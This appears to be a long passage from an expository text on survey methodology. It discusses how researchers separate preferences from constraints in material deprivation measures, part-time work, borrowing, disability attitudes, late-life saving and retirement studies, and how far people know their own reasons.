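Whether a household can afford an item depends on what else it buys, because a budget limits its total spending. Suppose a household has £30 a month left after paying for rent, food and bills. An internet connection costs £30 a month, and so does an evening out. The household can afford either but not both, and it chooses the evening out.

Suppose a household goes without internet to pay for an evening out, and would have both if it had another £30. It cannot afford the internet, and its choice shows that it prefers the evening out. Both reasons are true, and a respondent who has to pick one may reasonably pick either. The answer "don't want it" would be false, although someone who settled the matter long ago might give it anyway.

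Suppose the researcher's list of necessities includes the internet but not the evening out. A neighbour with the same £30 who prefers the internet gets a deprivation score of zero, while this household scores one. Halleröd points out that people whose priorities match the majority's will buy the listed items first, so they are less likely to count as poor than people with the same means and different tastes. In his Swedish data from 1992, 37% of people under 30 thought a stereo was necessary, against 9% of those over 64. He proposed keeping every item and weighting it by the share of people who call it a necessity. This reduces the effect of unusual tastes on the score but does not remove it.

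McKay (2004), in *Poverty or preference*, makes a stronger claim, based on two British surveys from 1999. Families who said they could not afford two or more necessities always had some things that the public did not consider necessary, and often had many. He concludes that these families lacked necessities because they preferred to buy other goods, not because they were poor.

The finding does show that these families had some room to choose, but the conclusion goes further than it needs to. The household in the example has a "non-necessity" but no internet connection, and it is still £30 short of what its neighbours may take for granted. Some non-necessities might also have been gifts, or bought in a better year. Mack similarly suggests that some people on higher incomes report enforced lacks because they were poor until recently and have not caught up, or because they are paying off debts.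 Researchers on the 2012 survey dealt with such cases by counting people as poor only if they also had a low income, which gave a poverty rate of 22%.

Dunn and Saunders found another sign that priorities affect the answers. The 1983 survey is the only one in the series in which the same people answered both sets of questions. For 32 of its 35 items, those who said they could not afford the item were comparatively unlikely to call it a necessity. Perhaps they said "can't afford" about things they would like but rank below other purchases. Or perhaps they had done without for so long that the item no longer seemed necessary. Under the first explanation, the count of enforced lacks would overstate hardship. Under the second, it would understate hardship, because some people in the same position will have come to say that they don't want the item at all.

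### McKay's objection and Hick's reply

McKay also found that some social groups were more likely than others to call a missing necessity a choice. His main concern was older people, who were more likely than younger people to say they did not want the things they lacked, although their incomes were lower. An analyst who took these answers literally would find relatively little poverty among the old, partly because of how they talk about their circumstances. McKay added that researchers who used the question were in effect counting people as poor only if they felt poor. He found that counting missing items, whatever the reason, was as reliable, though open to similar criticisms.

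The age difference has several possible explanations. Older people may really want fewer of the things on the list. They may have lowered their expectations to match their means, or they may dislike telling a stranger that they are short of money. If embarrassment is the cause, the speaker model differs by age, and an interviewer who applies younger people's percentages to older people will underestimate how many of them are limited.

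In *Poverty, preference or pensioners*, Hick (2013) tested whether it is worth asking people why they lack something. Using the British Household Panel Survey, he compared deprivation indices that counted only the items people lacked because they could not afford them with indices that counted every item they lacked. An index is *reliable* if its items tend to go together, as they should if they measure the same thing. It is *valid* if the people it identifies as deprived also show other signs of deprivation. Hick tested validity with odds ratios, which compare the odds of a problem in two groups, and with analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them.

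Including the reason made the index more reliable. It also made the index more valid when Hick compared it with people's own sense of being deprived and with most of the more objective measures. But ill health was more closely related to the simple count of missing items by both methods, and income group was too when he used analysis of variance. Hick explains these exceptions at least partly by age, since people in poor health or on low incomes were often old. He concludes that asking for the reason helps to separate poverty from preference in the population as a whole, but accepts that it works less well for some groups, especially older people.

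The agreement with people's own sense of deprivation is the weakest part of this evidence. If McKay is right that people must feel poor to say they cannot afford something, their answers will match that feeling even when it is mistaken. The objective measures matter more, and most of them support Hick. For the speaker model, his results suggest that limited people in general are more likely than unwilling ones to say "cannot afford". They do not show what percentage of each group says it, and the gap between the groups may be considerably smaller among older people.

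### Seven reasons for pensioners

By the time Hick published his reply, the British government had changed its questions for older people. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) commissioned research on the problem in 2007, and from May 2008 its Family Resources Survey, a large survey of household incomes and living conditions, included 15 new questions for older people. After asking about every item, the interviewer went back to the ones the respondent lacked and handed over a card with seven reasons. They included "I do not have the money for this" and "This is not something I want", and respondents could choose as many as applied. The interviewer recorded any reason that was not on the card as "other".

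McKay (2010), in *Using the new Family Resources Survey question block to measure material deprivation*, analysed the first eleven months of answers. As one check, he compared the incomes of people who gave different reasons. Those who blamed their health for not taking a holiday had a median income of £361 a week, which seemed fairly high, but some of it was disability benefit, which is meant to cover extra costs. Without disability benefits, the medians were as follows:

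| Answer | A week's holiday each year | Going out socially each month |
|---|---|---|
| Has or does this | £376 | £357 |
| No money for it | £285 | £279 |
| Not a priority on current income | £301 | £289 |
| No one to do it with or to help | £308 | £295 |
| Health or disability | £321 | £318 |
| Too much trouble or too tiring | £336 | £316 |
| Not relevant | £339 | £362 |
| Not wanted | £344 | £325 |
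| Other reason | £352 | £346 |

Those who said they had no money had the lowest incomes, as one would expect if people were mostly telling the truth. People who said they did not want a holiday had £32 a week less than people who took one. Some of them might have been unable to pay. But people who have had less money all their lives may also have travelled less and developed less of a taste for it, so their lower income does not prove that they gave a false reason.

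The card also showed limits that a choice between "can't afford" and "don't want" would have hidden. Health was the most common reason for not taking a holiday, with 1,146 mentions, compared with 891 for lack of money and 238 for not wanting one. It was also the most common reason for not going out, by an even wider margin. For a damp-free home, the most common answer was "other", so even seven reasons did not cover what many people had in mind.

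Of those who took no holiday, 14.7% gave two or more reasons, as did 13.3% of those who did not go out, but only 0.6% of those without a coat. This is direct evidence that the reasons can overlap, though it probably understates how often they do, because a person who has given one good reason may see no point in adding another.

The choice of which reasons count as deprivation can more than double the amount measured from the same set of answers. On average, pensioner households lacked 1.4 items for any reason, but only 0.5 because they had no money for them. Adding "not a priority for me on my current income" raised this to 0.7. Counting every reason except "not wanted" and "not relevant" raised it to 1.3.

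McKay compared the definitions by how closely each followed income. The correlation between the number of missing items and the logarithm of income was −0.18 when he counted only lack of money, and −0.23 when he counted every lack. The relationship with savings and other capital was also weaker for the narrow definition (−0.11 against −0.15). These differences are not clear evidence against the follow-up question, because wants can depend on income too. If richer pensioners are keener on holidays, a simple count of missing holidays will follow income closely without being a better measure of hardship. The narrow count also includes fewer lacks, which makes it a cruder measure.

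McKay recommended a fairly broad definition and argued in particular that health and disability should count. DWP's pensioner measure accordingly accepted poor health, tiredness, having nobody to go with and "other" reasons, as well as lack of money. This was the main official response to the problem with older people. Pensioners no longer had to say they were short of money for a lack to count, but someone who had given up wanting a thing could still answer "not wanted" and be left out of the figures.

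### The current official measures

DWP has since narrowed the pensioner measure again. Its *Update to measures using material deprivation for households below average income* (2025) sets out a new method for children, working-age adults and pensioners, starting with the financial year that ended in 2024. Interviewers ask about all the items before asking for reasons. For most items, people count as lacking the item only if they answer that they are short of the money for it, or that on their current income it is not a priority.

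The second answer combines a want and a limit. The household with £30 to spare in the example could truthfully give it as the reason for having no internet. Because DWP counts this answer, people do not have to say that they have no money at all, which may help those who are embarrassed. But a wealthy person could also choose it to mean that they would rather spend their money on something else.

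A child or pensioner counts as materially deprived if they lack at least four items on their list, and a working-age adult if they lack at least five. In the first year this gave rates of 28% for children, 23% for working-age adults and 11% for pensioners. The old measures had given 21%, 22% and 8% a year earlier. DWP warns against comparing the two years because the items, the order of the questions and the scoring all changed together. The seven-point rise for children therefore cannot show how much the wording alone matters.

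DWP says that using the broader set of reasons for pensioners would have made only a marginal difference in the new data. This is surprising because in McKay's figures from 2008–09, the broader set nearly doubled the average number of lacks, from 0.7 to 1.3. The list has changed since then, and DWP believes that asking for reasons separately now captures financial ones more accurately, although the old pensioner questions also had a separate follow-up. DWP may also be referring to the number of pensioners who cross the threshold, which can stay much the same even when the number of lacks per person changes.

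For eight items, DWP does not use a reason. It counts people as deprived of the item if they say that their home is damp or that they cannot keep it warm. DWP extended this treatment to three items, such as enough bedrooms for older children, because it saw no reason why anyone would not want them unless they were short of money. DWP therefore assumes that people want these items instead of relying on what they say. The assumption looks safe for a warm home, since only one of more than 350 answers in McKay's data gave not wanting one as the reason.

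The approach works only where tastes hardly differ. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) ran into this limit when it tried to extend its deprivation index to rank households across the whole range of living standards. Such an index has to include things that are not necessities, and people's tastes in these vary so much that going without one is weak evidence of a household's living standard. MSD concluded that it could not simply ask the enforced-lack question about them either.

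In the official definitions, DWP acknowledges that people can stop wanting what they can't have, which it calls an *adaptive preference*. It says these people should count as lacking the item, but that questions about constraints miss them. DWP's *Review of the UK Material Deprivation Measures* (2024), by researchers at the London School of Economics, reports evidence that such preferences lead people to under-report what they cannot afford. Halleröd reached a similar conclusion about adaptation in 2006, according to *Living Standards for Elders*. The review recommended further research on whether people are more likely to say "don't want" when their incomes are low, which might justify dropping the reason from more items.

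Questions about children raise a further difficulty, because a parent usually answers for the child. The review suggests that parents may be more likely than children to explain a missing item by saying the child doesn't want or need it. A parent might say this to avoid admitting that there is no money, or might believe it because the child has learned not to ask. The researchers recommended looking into whether interviewers could question children aged 11 and over directly.

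Despite these problems, governments still rely on affordability. European Union surveys also ask whether people lack things because they cannot afford them, and the alternative answer is usually just "other reason". This lets a person with a bad back answer without saying that they don't want a holiday, but it groups them with people who dislike travelling. In Britain, the government's new child poverty strategy will track deep material poverty, which counts children in families that cannot afford at least four of 13 essentials.

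### Working hours and loans

Economists use the same method to study work. Some part-time workers want a full-time job and cannot find one, while others prefer shorter hours, and the number of hours they work does not show which group they belong to. The US Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, asks part-time workers why they work part time. Before its redesign in 1994, analysts inferred from certain reasons, such as being unable to find a full-time job, that a person wanted full-time work. Since then, interviewers have also asked directly whether people want to work full time and are available to do so, which lowered the count of involuntary part-time workers.

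The redesign separated two questions that the old method had combined. A person may truthfully say that there were no full-time jobs and still be content with part-time hours. Such a person resembles the households in the imaginary town that neither want a car nor could have one. This person would turn down a full-time job, so counting people like this as involuntary part-time workers would exaggerate how many would move into full-time work if job prospects improved.

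The question about availability, however, creates a new ambiguity. A mother who wants a full-time job but has no childcare may have to say that she is not available. She has both a want and a limit, but the official category covers people whose hours are short for economic reasons, such as a lack of work, so it leaves her out. Whether it should include her depends on how it is used. An economist measuring the demand for labour may have good reason to exclude her, while a council deciding whether to open a nursery would want to know about her.

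Some people want a loan but don't apply because they expect to be refused, even though a lender might have approved them. Economists call them *discouraged borrowers*. Lenders' records show who applied and was refused, but not who wanted a loan and never applied, so the lender's files in the earlier example, which identified 20 eager buyers, would have missed any discouraged borrowers. In a 1990 article on access to credit in the United States, Tullio Jappelli used survey answers to identify these people and counted them as constrained, along with those whom lenders had turned down.

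The answers of discouraged borrowers are evidence that they want a loan and expect to be refused, but not that a lender would refuse them. Some would have got the loan if they had applied, and they need accurate information about their chances. Those who are right to expect a refusal would need a different lender or a higher income.

People may also face limits that they have never noticed. A household that does not want a car has no reason to find out whether a bank would lend it the money for one. If an interviewer asks why it has no car, it will truthfully say that it does not want one. But if it later wants a car, perhaps because a child is born or the bus route closes, it may apply for a loan and discover that no bank would ever have lent it the money.

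## Asking "would you change this if you could?"

An interviewer who cannot tell honest reasons from excuses can ask a household whether it would have a car if it could, instead of asking why it has none. The household then has to imagine the limit gone and say what it would choose. This helps with households that neither want a car nor could have one. They can truthfully give either reason for going without, but the only truthful answer to the new question is no.

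Even when the answer is truthful, an observer can infer only a limited amount from it.

| Answer from a household without a car | What an observer can infer | What the observer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It prefers having a car, under the conditions it imagined, and something stands in the way | What stands in the way, and whether the household would pay what a car costs |
| No | It does not prefer having a car, under the conditions it imagined | Whether it could have one, and whether it would say yes under other conditions |

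In both rows the inference depends on what the household imagined, which the interviewer did not specify.

### Two ways to hear "if you could"

Suppose a car is worth £200 a month to a household and would cost £250 a month including the loan, but a bank has refused the loan. If the household takes "if you could" to mean "if the bank agreed", it will say no, because the car would cost £50 a month more than it is worth. If it takes the words to mean "if money were no object", it will say yes. Its wants are the same in both cases. The answers differ because the second reading removes the price as well as the bank's refusal.

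Both readings are valid. A bank that wants to know how many borrowers it would gain by relaxing its rules needs the first, and a council planning to lend out cars for free needs the second. But if the bank counted answers from people who had the second reading in mind, it would overestimate how many borrowers it would gain.

The words "if you could" leave more than the price open. A car might have side effects, such as the loss of a front garden to a parking space. The household might need time to adjust, because a car tomorrow is of little use to people who haven't learned to drive. The answer might also depend on what other people get, since a household might want a car on today's roads but not if everyone else in town got one too. People fill in these gaps themselves, so two households with identical wants can give different answers because they imagined different things.

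In *How to Run Surveys* (2023), a guide for economists, Stantcheva advises that each question ask about one thing and hold everything else as constant as possible. She says respondents also need to know that everything else is constant. An interviewer who asks only "would you change this if you could?" has one change in mind, but respondents don't know what stays the same.

### When the limit is other people's conduct

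A student who uses TikTok every day can stop at any time but still faces a limit. The student can use the app along with everyone else or go without it while everyone else uses it, and prefers to use it. No student acting alone can choose a university where nobody uses it.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this problem with college students, who had incentives to answer truthfully. A *collective trap* is a product that people use although they would prefer it not to exist. The standard measure of a product's value to its users takes everyone else's use as given. By that measure, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform does to people who stay off it, the effect on welfare became negative. The paper also reports that large shares of active users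 would prefer each platform not to exist.

Both measures can be right about the same person, as in the following hypothetical example of a student. The values are in dollars a month, with the present situation set at zero.

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| The student and everyone else use the app | $0 |
| Everyone else uses the app and the student does not | −$40 |
| Nobody uses the app | +$15 |

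A researcher would have to pay the student $40 to quit the app while everyone else stays on it, so the standard measure values the app at $40 a month for this student. Yet the student would pay up to $15 for nobody to have it. Being the only one without the app is therefore $55 worse for the student than nobody having it, and using the app recovers $40 of that loss. The standard measure counts the $40 as a benefit but leaves out the $55 loss.

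"Would you give it up if you could?" is therefore a poor question here unless the researcher states who else would give it up. A student will say no if they imagine being the only one to leave, but yes if they imagine everybody leaving.

The result may not apply as well to people other than college students. Students live among people who use the same apps, so they may lose more by staying away than a middle-aged person would. They also had to imagine what their friends would do without the platforms, and they may have expected more social time than they would get. And while large shares of users would be glad to see the platforms go, some would not.

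The mechanism also applies to products other than apps. Bursztyn and colleagues mention luxury brands, because people who own none may have a lower status when others own them. In the imaginary town, the 40 households with cars seemed easy to classify, since they evidently wanted a car and could have one. But if shops have moved to the edge of town because most customers drive, some of those owners may want a car given how everyone else travels, yet prefer a town in which nobody needs one.

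### Cures that people decline

In *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists*, Hahn and Belt (2004) tested the common assumption that anyone with a disability would get rid of it if they could. They studied members of ADAPT, an American protest group that first campaigned for accessible public transport, and later for help that would let disabled people live at home instead of in nursing homes. They analysed 156 questionnaires from two protest events, in 1995 and 1998. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they would not want a cure "even if I could take a magic pill".

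Forty-seven percent agreed, 45% disagreed and 8% chose the middle of the scale. Anyone who assumed that everyone in the group wanted a cure and just couldn't get one would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

The magic pill removes the medical limit, and most people would probably assume it also removes pain, risk and expense, but it leaves open what else about the person would change. The blog *Disabled People Explained* is by a writer who is four feet tall and has a deeply curved spine. The writer would love to breathe better, but cannot imagine who they would be with a different height and physique, and thinks of a cure as closer to replacement than repair. They would therefore say yes to better breathing but perhaps no to a cure. The same writer suggests that people who became disabled recently often see an impairment as an unwanted breakdown, because they vividly remember life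 before it.

The survey fits that suggestion. Respondents whose disability began in adulthood scored about 0.7 points lower on refusing the pill, after allowing for other differences. An index that Hahn and Belt call affirmation of disability was a stronger predictor. People at the top of the index scored about 3.5 points higher on refusal than people at the bottom. Hahn and Belt infer that a cure threatens a valued sense of self. However, the index includes statements such as "I feel proud to be a person with a disability", and another about being glad to be disabled. Somebody who is glad to be disabled has nearly answered the question about the pill already, so a high score on the index does little to explain the refusal.

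The data did not show that people disabled since childhood had less trust in health professionals in general. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that these people had lost faith in doctors after years of failed treatment.

The speaker model deserves some suspicion. Police had tried to infiltrate ADAPT and its members would not have trusted strangers, so Hahn, who was disabled and involved in the movement, ran the survey himself. He interviewed many respondents face to face because they could not communicate by ordinary speech or writing. Some may have given the answer they thought a fellow activist would respect. The wording could also have led more people to refuse the cure, because refusing meant agreeing with the statement. Stantcheva lists *acquiescence bias*, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one hears, among the common faults of surveys.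 Neither fault seems likely to account for all of the 47%, but either could have added to it.

The figure is also weak evidence about disabled people in general. ADAPT members risk arrest for their cause, and Hahn and Belt do not claim that these members are typical. The survey did not record the type or severity of anyone's disability. It measured attitudes to a pill that does not exist, so it cannot show what the same people would do about a real treatment.

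Someone who would decline the pill may still want ramps, lifts and a paid assistant. The pill would remove a limit in the body, while much of what ADAPT campaigned for would remove limits in the surroundings.

### Leaning towards the present state

Some people may refuse an offer more because it would be a change than because of what is offered. *Status quo bias* is psychologists' term for preferring the present state merely because it is the present state. It is a particular problem for a question that begins "would you change".

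In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine an experience machine that could give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers have often taken this as evidence that people want contact with reality and not just pleasant experiences. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life inside such a machine, and to choose between staying and leaving for reality. Many chose to stay, but most should have left if people refuse to plug in only because they want contact with reality.

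The reversal changes more than the starting point, so it does not prove that the usual refusal is a bias. A student who left the machine would also lose everyone they know. The answers also depended on what reality would be like: few students wanted to leave when the scenario said that they were prisoners in real life. Still, anyone who thinks the usual refusal shows only a desire for reality has to explain the answers to the reversed question.

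In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this kind of comparison into a general check, the *reversal test*. If people think an increase in something, such as working hours, would be bad, the questioner asks them about a decrease. If they reject that too, they are implying that the present level is about the best one available, and Bostrom and Ord argue that they owe a reason for thinking so. A worker who chose her own hours has an obvious reason, but a worker whose hours were set by historical accident may not have one.

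For a yes-or-no matter such as owning a car, a little algebra shows what the second question adds. Let d be how much better a household's life would be with a car than without one, after all costs. Let s be the extra weight it gives to staying as it is. A household without a car accepts one if

d > s

and a household with a car gives it up if

d < −s

An interviewer can ask a household without a car whether it would take one, and then whether it would give up a car if it owned one. If it says no and then yes, d is below −s, so it really prefers life without a car. If it says no both times, d is between −s and s. The household may want a car slightly or not at all, but we can't tell which because its attachment to the present could explain both answers.

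The weight s can be rational, because learning to drive takes months and selling a car is a nuisance. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of switching can be a good reason to keep things as they are, and they proposed a *double reversal test* to allow for it. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a treatment that raises it by the same amount. Later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody prevents it. People who would let it rise, but who had earlier objected to raising it, probably favored the old level only because it was the existing one.

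A household can face the same sequence. Its bus route closes for a year, and a relative lends the family a car to make up for it. When the bus returns, the family can keep the car or give it back. If they would keep it, their earlier claim to be happy with just the bus looks more like inertia, although a year of driving may also have given them a taste for cars.

The test gives a mixed result on the cure question. The blog's writer would like to breathe better and presumably not worse, so the writer shows no general resistance to change on that point. The writer's reason against a complete cure, that the person who benefited would hardly be the same one, is the sort Bostrom and Ord ask for. The effect of age in the ADAPT survey fits either account, because people disabled since childhood have had the longest time both to build an identity around their disability and to get used to it.

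### Specifying the whole choice set

A researcher can repair the question by describing everything that bears on the choice, instead of removing one limit and leaving the rest to the imagination. The choice-set formula for P(j), the share of people who choose option j, had to sum over every choice set they might have had. If the researcher lays down a single choice set O* and everyone answers on that basis, then P(O*) = 1. Every other term disappears and the formula becomes

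P(j) = P(j chosen from O*)

The answers then reflect only wants. The economists John Ameriks, Andrew Caplin and their colleagues call such questions *strategic survey questions*. They design each one to match a decision in an economic model, so the answer translates directly into numbers that describe a person's wants.

### Saving for care or for heirs

Retired Americans spend their savings more slowly than simple economic models predict. They may want to leave money to their heirs, or they may be afraid of needing *long-term care*, help with everyday activities such as bathing, eating and dressing. According to *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2020), between a third and a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home, where a private room costs an average of $92,000 a year.

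Money in the bank can pay for care or go to heirs, and the saver never has to say which it is for. If the saver dies without needing care, the heirs get the money anyway. Ameriks and colleagues found that their wealth data fit people with a strong wish to leave money and a weaker wish to spend on care just as well as people with the reverse.

So they asked savers to imagine being 85, living alone in a rented home, and having $100,000 to divide between their own spending and a bequest. Each dollar could go to only one of the two. *Strategic Survey Methods and Life Cycle Models* (Caplin, 2015) sets out the rules the savers received.

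| What a bare question would leave open | What the scenario fixed |
|---|---|
| How long the person will live | Exactly 12 more months |
| State of health | Needs help with everyday activities throughout |
| Other money | None |
| Medical bills | Insurance pays for hospital, doctors and medicines |
| Public care | Not available |
| Unspent money | Cannot go to heirs or anyone else |

The last rule matters most. In real life, money that a person sets aside for care and never spends becomes a bequest by default. Under this rule, that money is lost, so respondents had to decide how much they wanted to leave.

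For each scenario, the researchers first explained which trade-off interested them, so that nobody had to guess, then described the situation and listed the rules. Respondents took a short test on the rules, and anyone who made a mistake got a second attempt. They then moved a slider that showed how much went to each purpose. The slider had no starting position, because people tend to stay close to any figure they are given. Finally, respondents answered again with $150,000 and with $200,000.

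The model behind the question is simple enough to solve by hand. Let W be the total and x the amount for care, with the rest going to heirs. People divide the money so that the last dollar is worth the same in both uses, which in this model means

θ₁(x + κ₁) = θ₂(W − x + κ₂)

The subscript 1 stands for care and 2 for bequests. A larger θ makes an extra dollar less valuable in that use. A negative κ means that the use is a necessity with a minimum to meet first, and a positive κ means that it is a luxury. Solving for x gives

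x = [θ₂(W + κ₂) − θ₁κ₁] / (θ₁ + θ₂)

A single answer would fit many combinations of these four numbers. Answers at several values of W show how x changes as W grows, which depends only on the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂. To learn more, the researchers needed the other questions. One offered a gamble over a year's spending, which measures aversion to risk. Another asked respondents to split $100,000 between a plan that paid out only if they needed care and one that paid out only if they did not. The chance of needing care was 25%, and each dollar in the care plan paid out four dollars. Most people put between $30,000 and $50,000 into the care plan, which would give them $120,000 to $200,000 if they needed care and $70,000 to $50,000 if they did not.

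Ameriks and colleagues combined the answers with data on actual wealth and estimated θ₁ = 0.67 and θ₂ = 1.09, with κ₁ = −37.44 and κ₂ = 7.83 in thousands of dollars. These estimates imply that people regard care as a necessity that costs at least $37,000 a year, and bequests as a mild luxury. With these values, the formula implies that a person with $100,000 would keep about $81,000 for care, a person with $150,000 about $112,000, and a person with $200,000 about $143,000. These amounts are rough, because the standard error of θ₁ is more than half its size, but their direction agrees with the raw answers, in which many respondents left their heirs nothing even with $200,000 to divide.

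The researchers then simulated whole lifetimes with different wants switched off.

| Wants in the simulation | Average bequest |
|---|---|
| As estimated | $505,000 |
| No wish to leave a bequest | $336,000 |
| Spending on care valued like ordinary spending | $302,000 |
| Neither | $235,000 |

People with no wish to leave anything still left two-thirds as much, because they had saved for bad luck that did not come or for a longer life than they had. Someone who took a large estate as proof of a strong wish to provide for heirs would mostly be seeing money that was saved as a precaution and never spent.

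Using the wealth data alone, Ameriks and colleagues also found that people valued care more than bequests, but with very large margins of error, which the survey answers narrowed. Estimates of people's wants based only on wealth predicted the survey answers rather badly. Estimates based only on the answers predicted too much saving among people in the middle and lower parts of the sample and too little near the top. The main estimates are a compromise between the two kinds of evidence, in which the researchers gave the wealth data more weight than the usual statistical rule would have.

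Other economists have looked at what people buy and reached the opposite conclusion. Few Americans have long-term care insurance, and studies that treat this as a free choice find that people have a weak wish to spend on care and a strong wish to leave money when they die. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the policies on sale are poor, so people may want cover but reject what the market offers. An earlier paper, *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2016), used strategic questions to examine how much lack of interest and poor policies each contributed to low coverage.

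### Retired people and flexible jobs

A study of retirement applies the same method to a case closer to the carless town. Many Americans go straight from full-time work to not working. They may have had enough of working, or employers may not offer the kind of work they would accept. In *Older Americans Would Work Longer if Jobs Were Flexible*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) found that only 11% of people who retired directly from their main career had looked for another job. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the other 89% might not have wanted a job, or might have expected to find nothing suitable, like the discouraged borrowers who never apply for a loan.

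To take job search out of the question, the researchers asked 1,771 people who were not working to imagine being offered a job that matched their last one in occupation, pay, hours and everything else that mattered to them. The offer would stay open for a short time, perhaps a week. Anyone who accepted could leave later, and anyone who declined could look for other work or stay retired. Respondents who accepted then said how far the pay could fall before they would refuse, and those who declined said how far it would have to rise for them to accept. In a second version, respondents could choose their hours at the same hourly rate.

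About 40% would have gone back to their old job on the old hours. About 60% would have gone back if they could choose their hours, and a fifth would have accepted an hourly pay cut of more than 20%. Among those who had retired directly from their careers, about a third would have accepted the old hours, although hardly any had looked for work. The typical respondent who accepted the flexible job would have cut their hours by only about a tenth.

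Because the two versions differ only in the hours, the rise of 20 percentage points is better evidence than either figure alone. Somebody who says yes too readily will probably do so both times, so the comparison cancels out much of that bias. Actual job changes support the same conclusion. Of the people who took another job after their main career, 24% had been able to vary their hours in the old job, and 54% could in the new one. People who stayed in the same industry gained flexibility almost as often as those who changed (44% against 51%), so the increase doesn't seem to be just a side effect of moving into industries where flexible hours are common.

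Ameriks and colleagues conclude that a lack of acceptable jobs, real or perceived, keeps many older people out of work. That is plausible, but the imaginary offer removed the applications, the interviews and the risk of rejection as well as the shortage of suitable jobs. A retired engineer who would accept a job offer might still not spend three months looking for one. Ameriks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from employers, so they cannot say how many such jobs could exist.

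The respondents were also clients of Vanguard, an investment company, who were 55 or over and had at least $10,000 in their accounts. They were healthier, richer and better educated than most Americans of their age, and few had done heavy physical work. This helps the researchers, because poor health was less likely to be the real obstacle. But a retired roofer with a bad back might answer differently.

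### Accepting the scenario and foreseeing the choice

The repaired question still depends on people answering from the choice set that the researcher described. If some of them substitute another set O′, the formula has two terms again:

P(yes) = P(yes from O*) × P(O*) + P(yes from O′) × P(O′)

Suppose a fifth of the retired respondents pictured a more pleasant job than their old one, and all of them said yes. If 60% accepted overall, only half of the others accepted the job on offer, since (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. The tests on the rules help somewhat. In the long-term care survey, the great majority of respondents answered nearly all the test questions correctly. But a person can remember that the scenario has no public care and still feel, when moving the slider, that the government would surely step in.

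A detailed scenario can also leave out something important. The care questions did not specify whether respondents would spend the money at home or in a nursing home. In *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, Achou, De Donder and colleagues (2023) wrote strategic questions that separated the two and found that people valued extra money considerably more if they received care at home.

Respondents must also be able to foresee what they would choose. A healthy person of 60 may know very little about what money is worth to someone of 85 who cannot dress alone. When Caplin and his colleagues asked people after the survey how they had coped, just over half said the trade-offs were very clear, but only 23% said they could place themselves in the scenarios very well. Another 61% said they could do so moderately well. Some 18% had never thought about the issues before.

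In one check, Caplin and his colleagues compared the wants they had inferred from people's answers with what the same people said about buying particular products. An *annuity* pays a fixed income for life in return for a lump sum, and it should appeal to people who fear outliving their savings and care little about bequests. The researchers calculated from the strategic questions that over 90% of respondents should want an ideal annuity at a fair price, but when asked directly, fewer than 25% were interested. Demand for an ideal form of care insurance also fell short of the prediction, though by less.

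Caplin treats the gap as a sign that the model leaves out something people want. Demand tended to fall further short of the prediction among respondents who gave more money to their families. These respondents may want to keep savings at hand to help relatives during their own lifetime, and they could not show this under the rules of the care-or-bequest scenario.

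## Free explanations of choices and how far people know their own reasons

If an interviewer had asked savers to explain in their own words why they turned down an annuity, they might have mentioned relatives they wanted to help. Free explanations can include reasons that the author of a fixed list of answers didn't think of.

Suppose a household in the imaginary town explains why it has no car: "We nearly bought one in the spring. But my son is the only one who drives, he's nineteen, and the insurance would have cost more than the car. So we stopped looking, and now we're used to the bus." If a card had offered only "cannot afford it" and "do not want it", the household could have ticked either. In its explanation, the household names the price of insuring a young driver as the limit, so cheaper car loans might not help. It also says that it wanted a car first, then met the limit, then lost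 interest. Another household might never have wanted a car and only later have heard what insurance costs. If insurance became cheaper, the first household might start looking again, but the second would not.

Free explanations are harder to count, because somebody has to sort them into categories and two people may sort them differently. Imagine that two coders read 100 explanations, and each puts 60 under "limit" and 40 under "want". Sorting at random in those proportions, they would still agree about 52 times, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. If the coders agree on 85 explanations,

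kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The household with the nineteen-year-old would probably divide the coders, unless they could put one explanation in both categories.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A household may leave out the bank's refusal just because it thought of something else first, so a coder who simply counts mentions of money will miss some limited households.

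All of this takes for granted that people know why they did what they did, which psychologists have disputed for decades.

### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, someone asked for a reason looks for a plausible cause, using theories about behaviour common in their culture. This may feel like looking inward, but an outsider could use the same theories to explain the choice.

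In one experiment, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked, for example, to name a detergent. The expected answer in that case was Tide. Across eight sets of words, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, although nearly all of them remembered nearly all the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

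Some of those explanations may have been true. Since 10% of students gave the expected answer without learning the word pair, about half of those who gave it after learning the pair would have done so anyway, and the experiment doesn't show which ones. For the rest, the pair might have worked only because they already knew Tide from home. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more.

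When asked directly about the word pairs, however, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. Their reports did not match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs could have affected.

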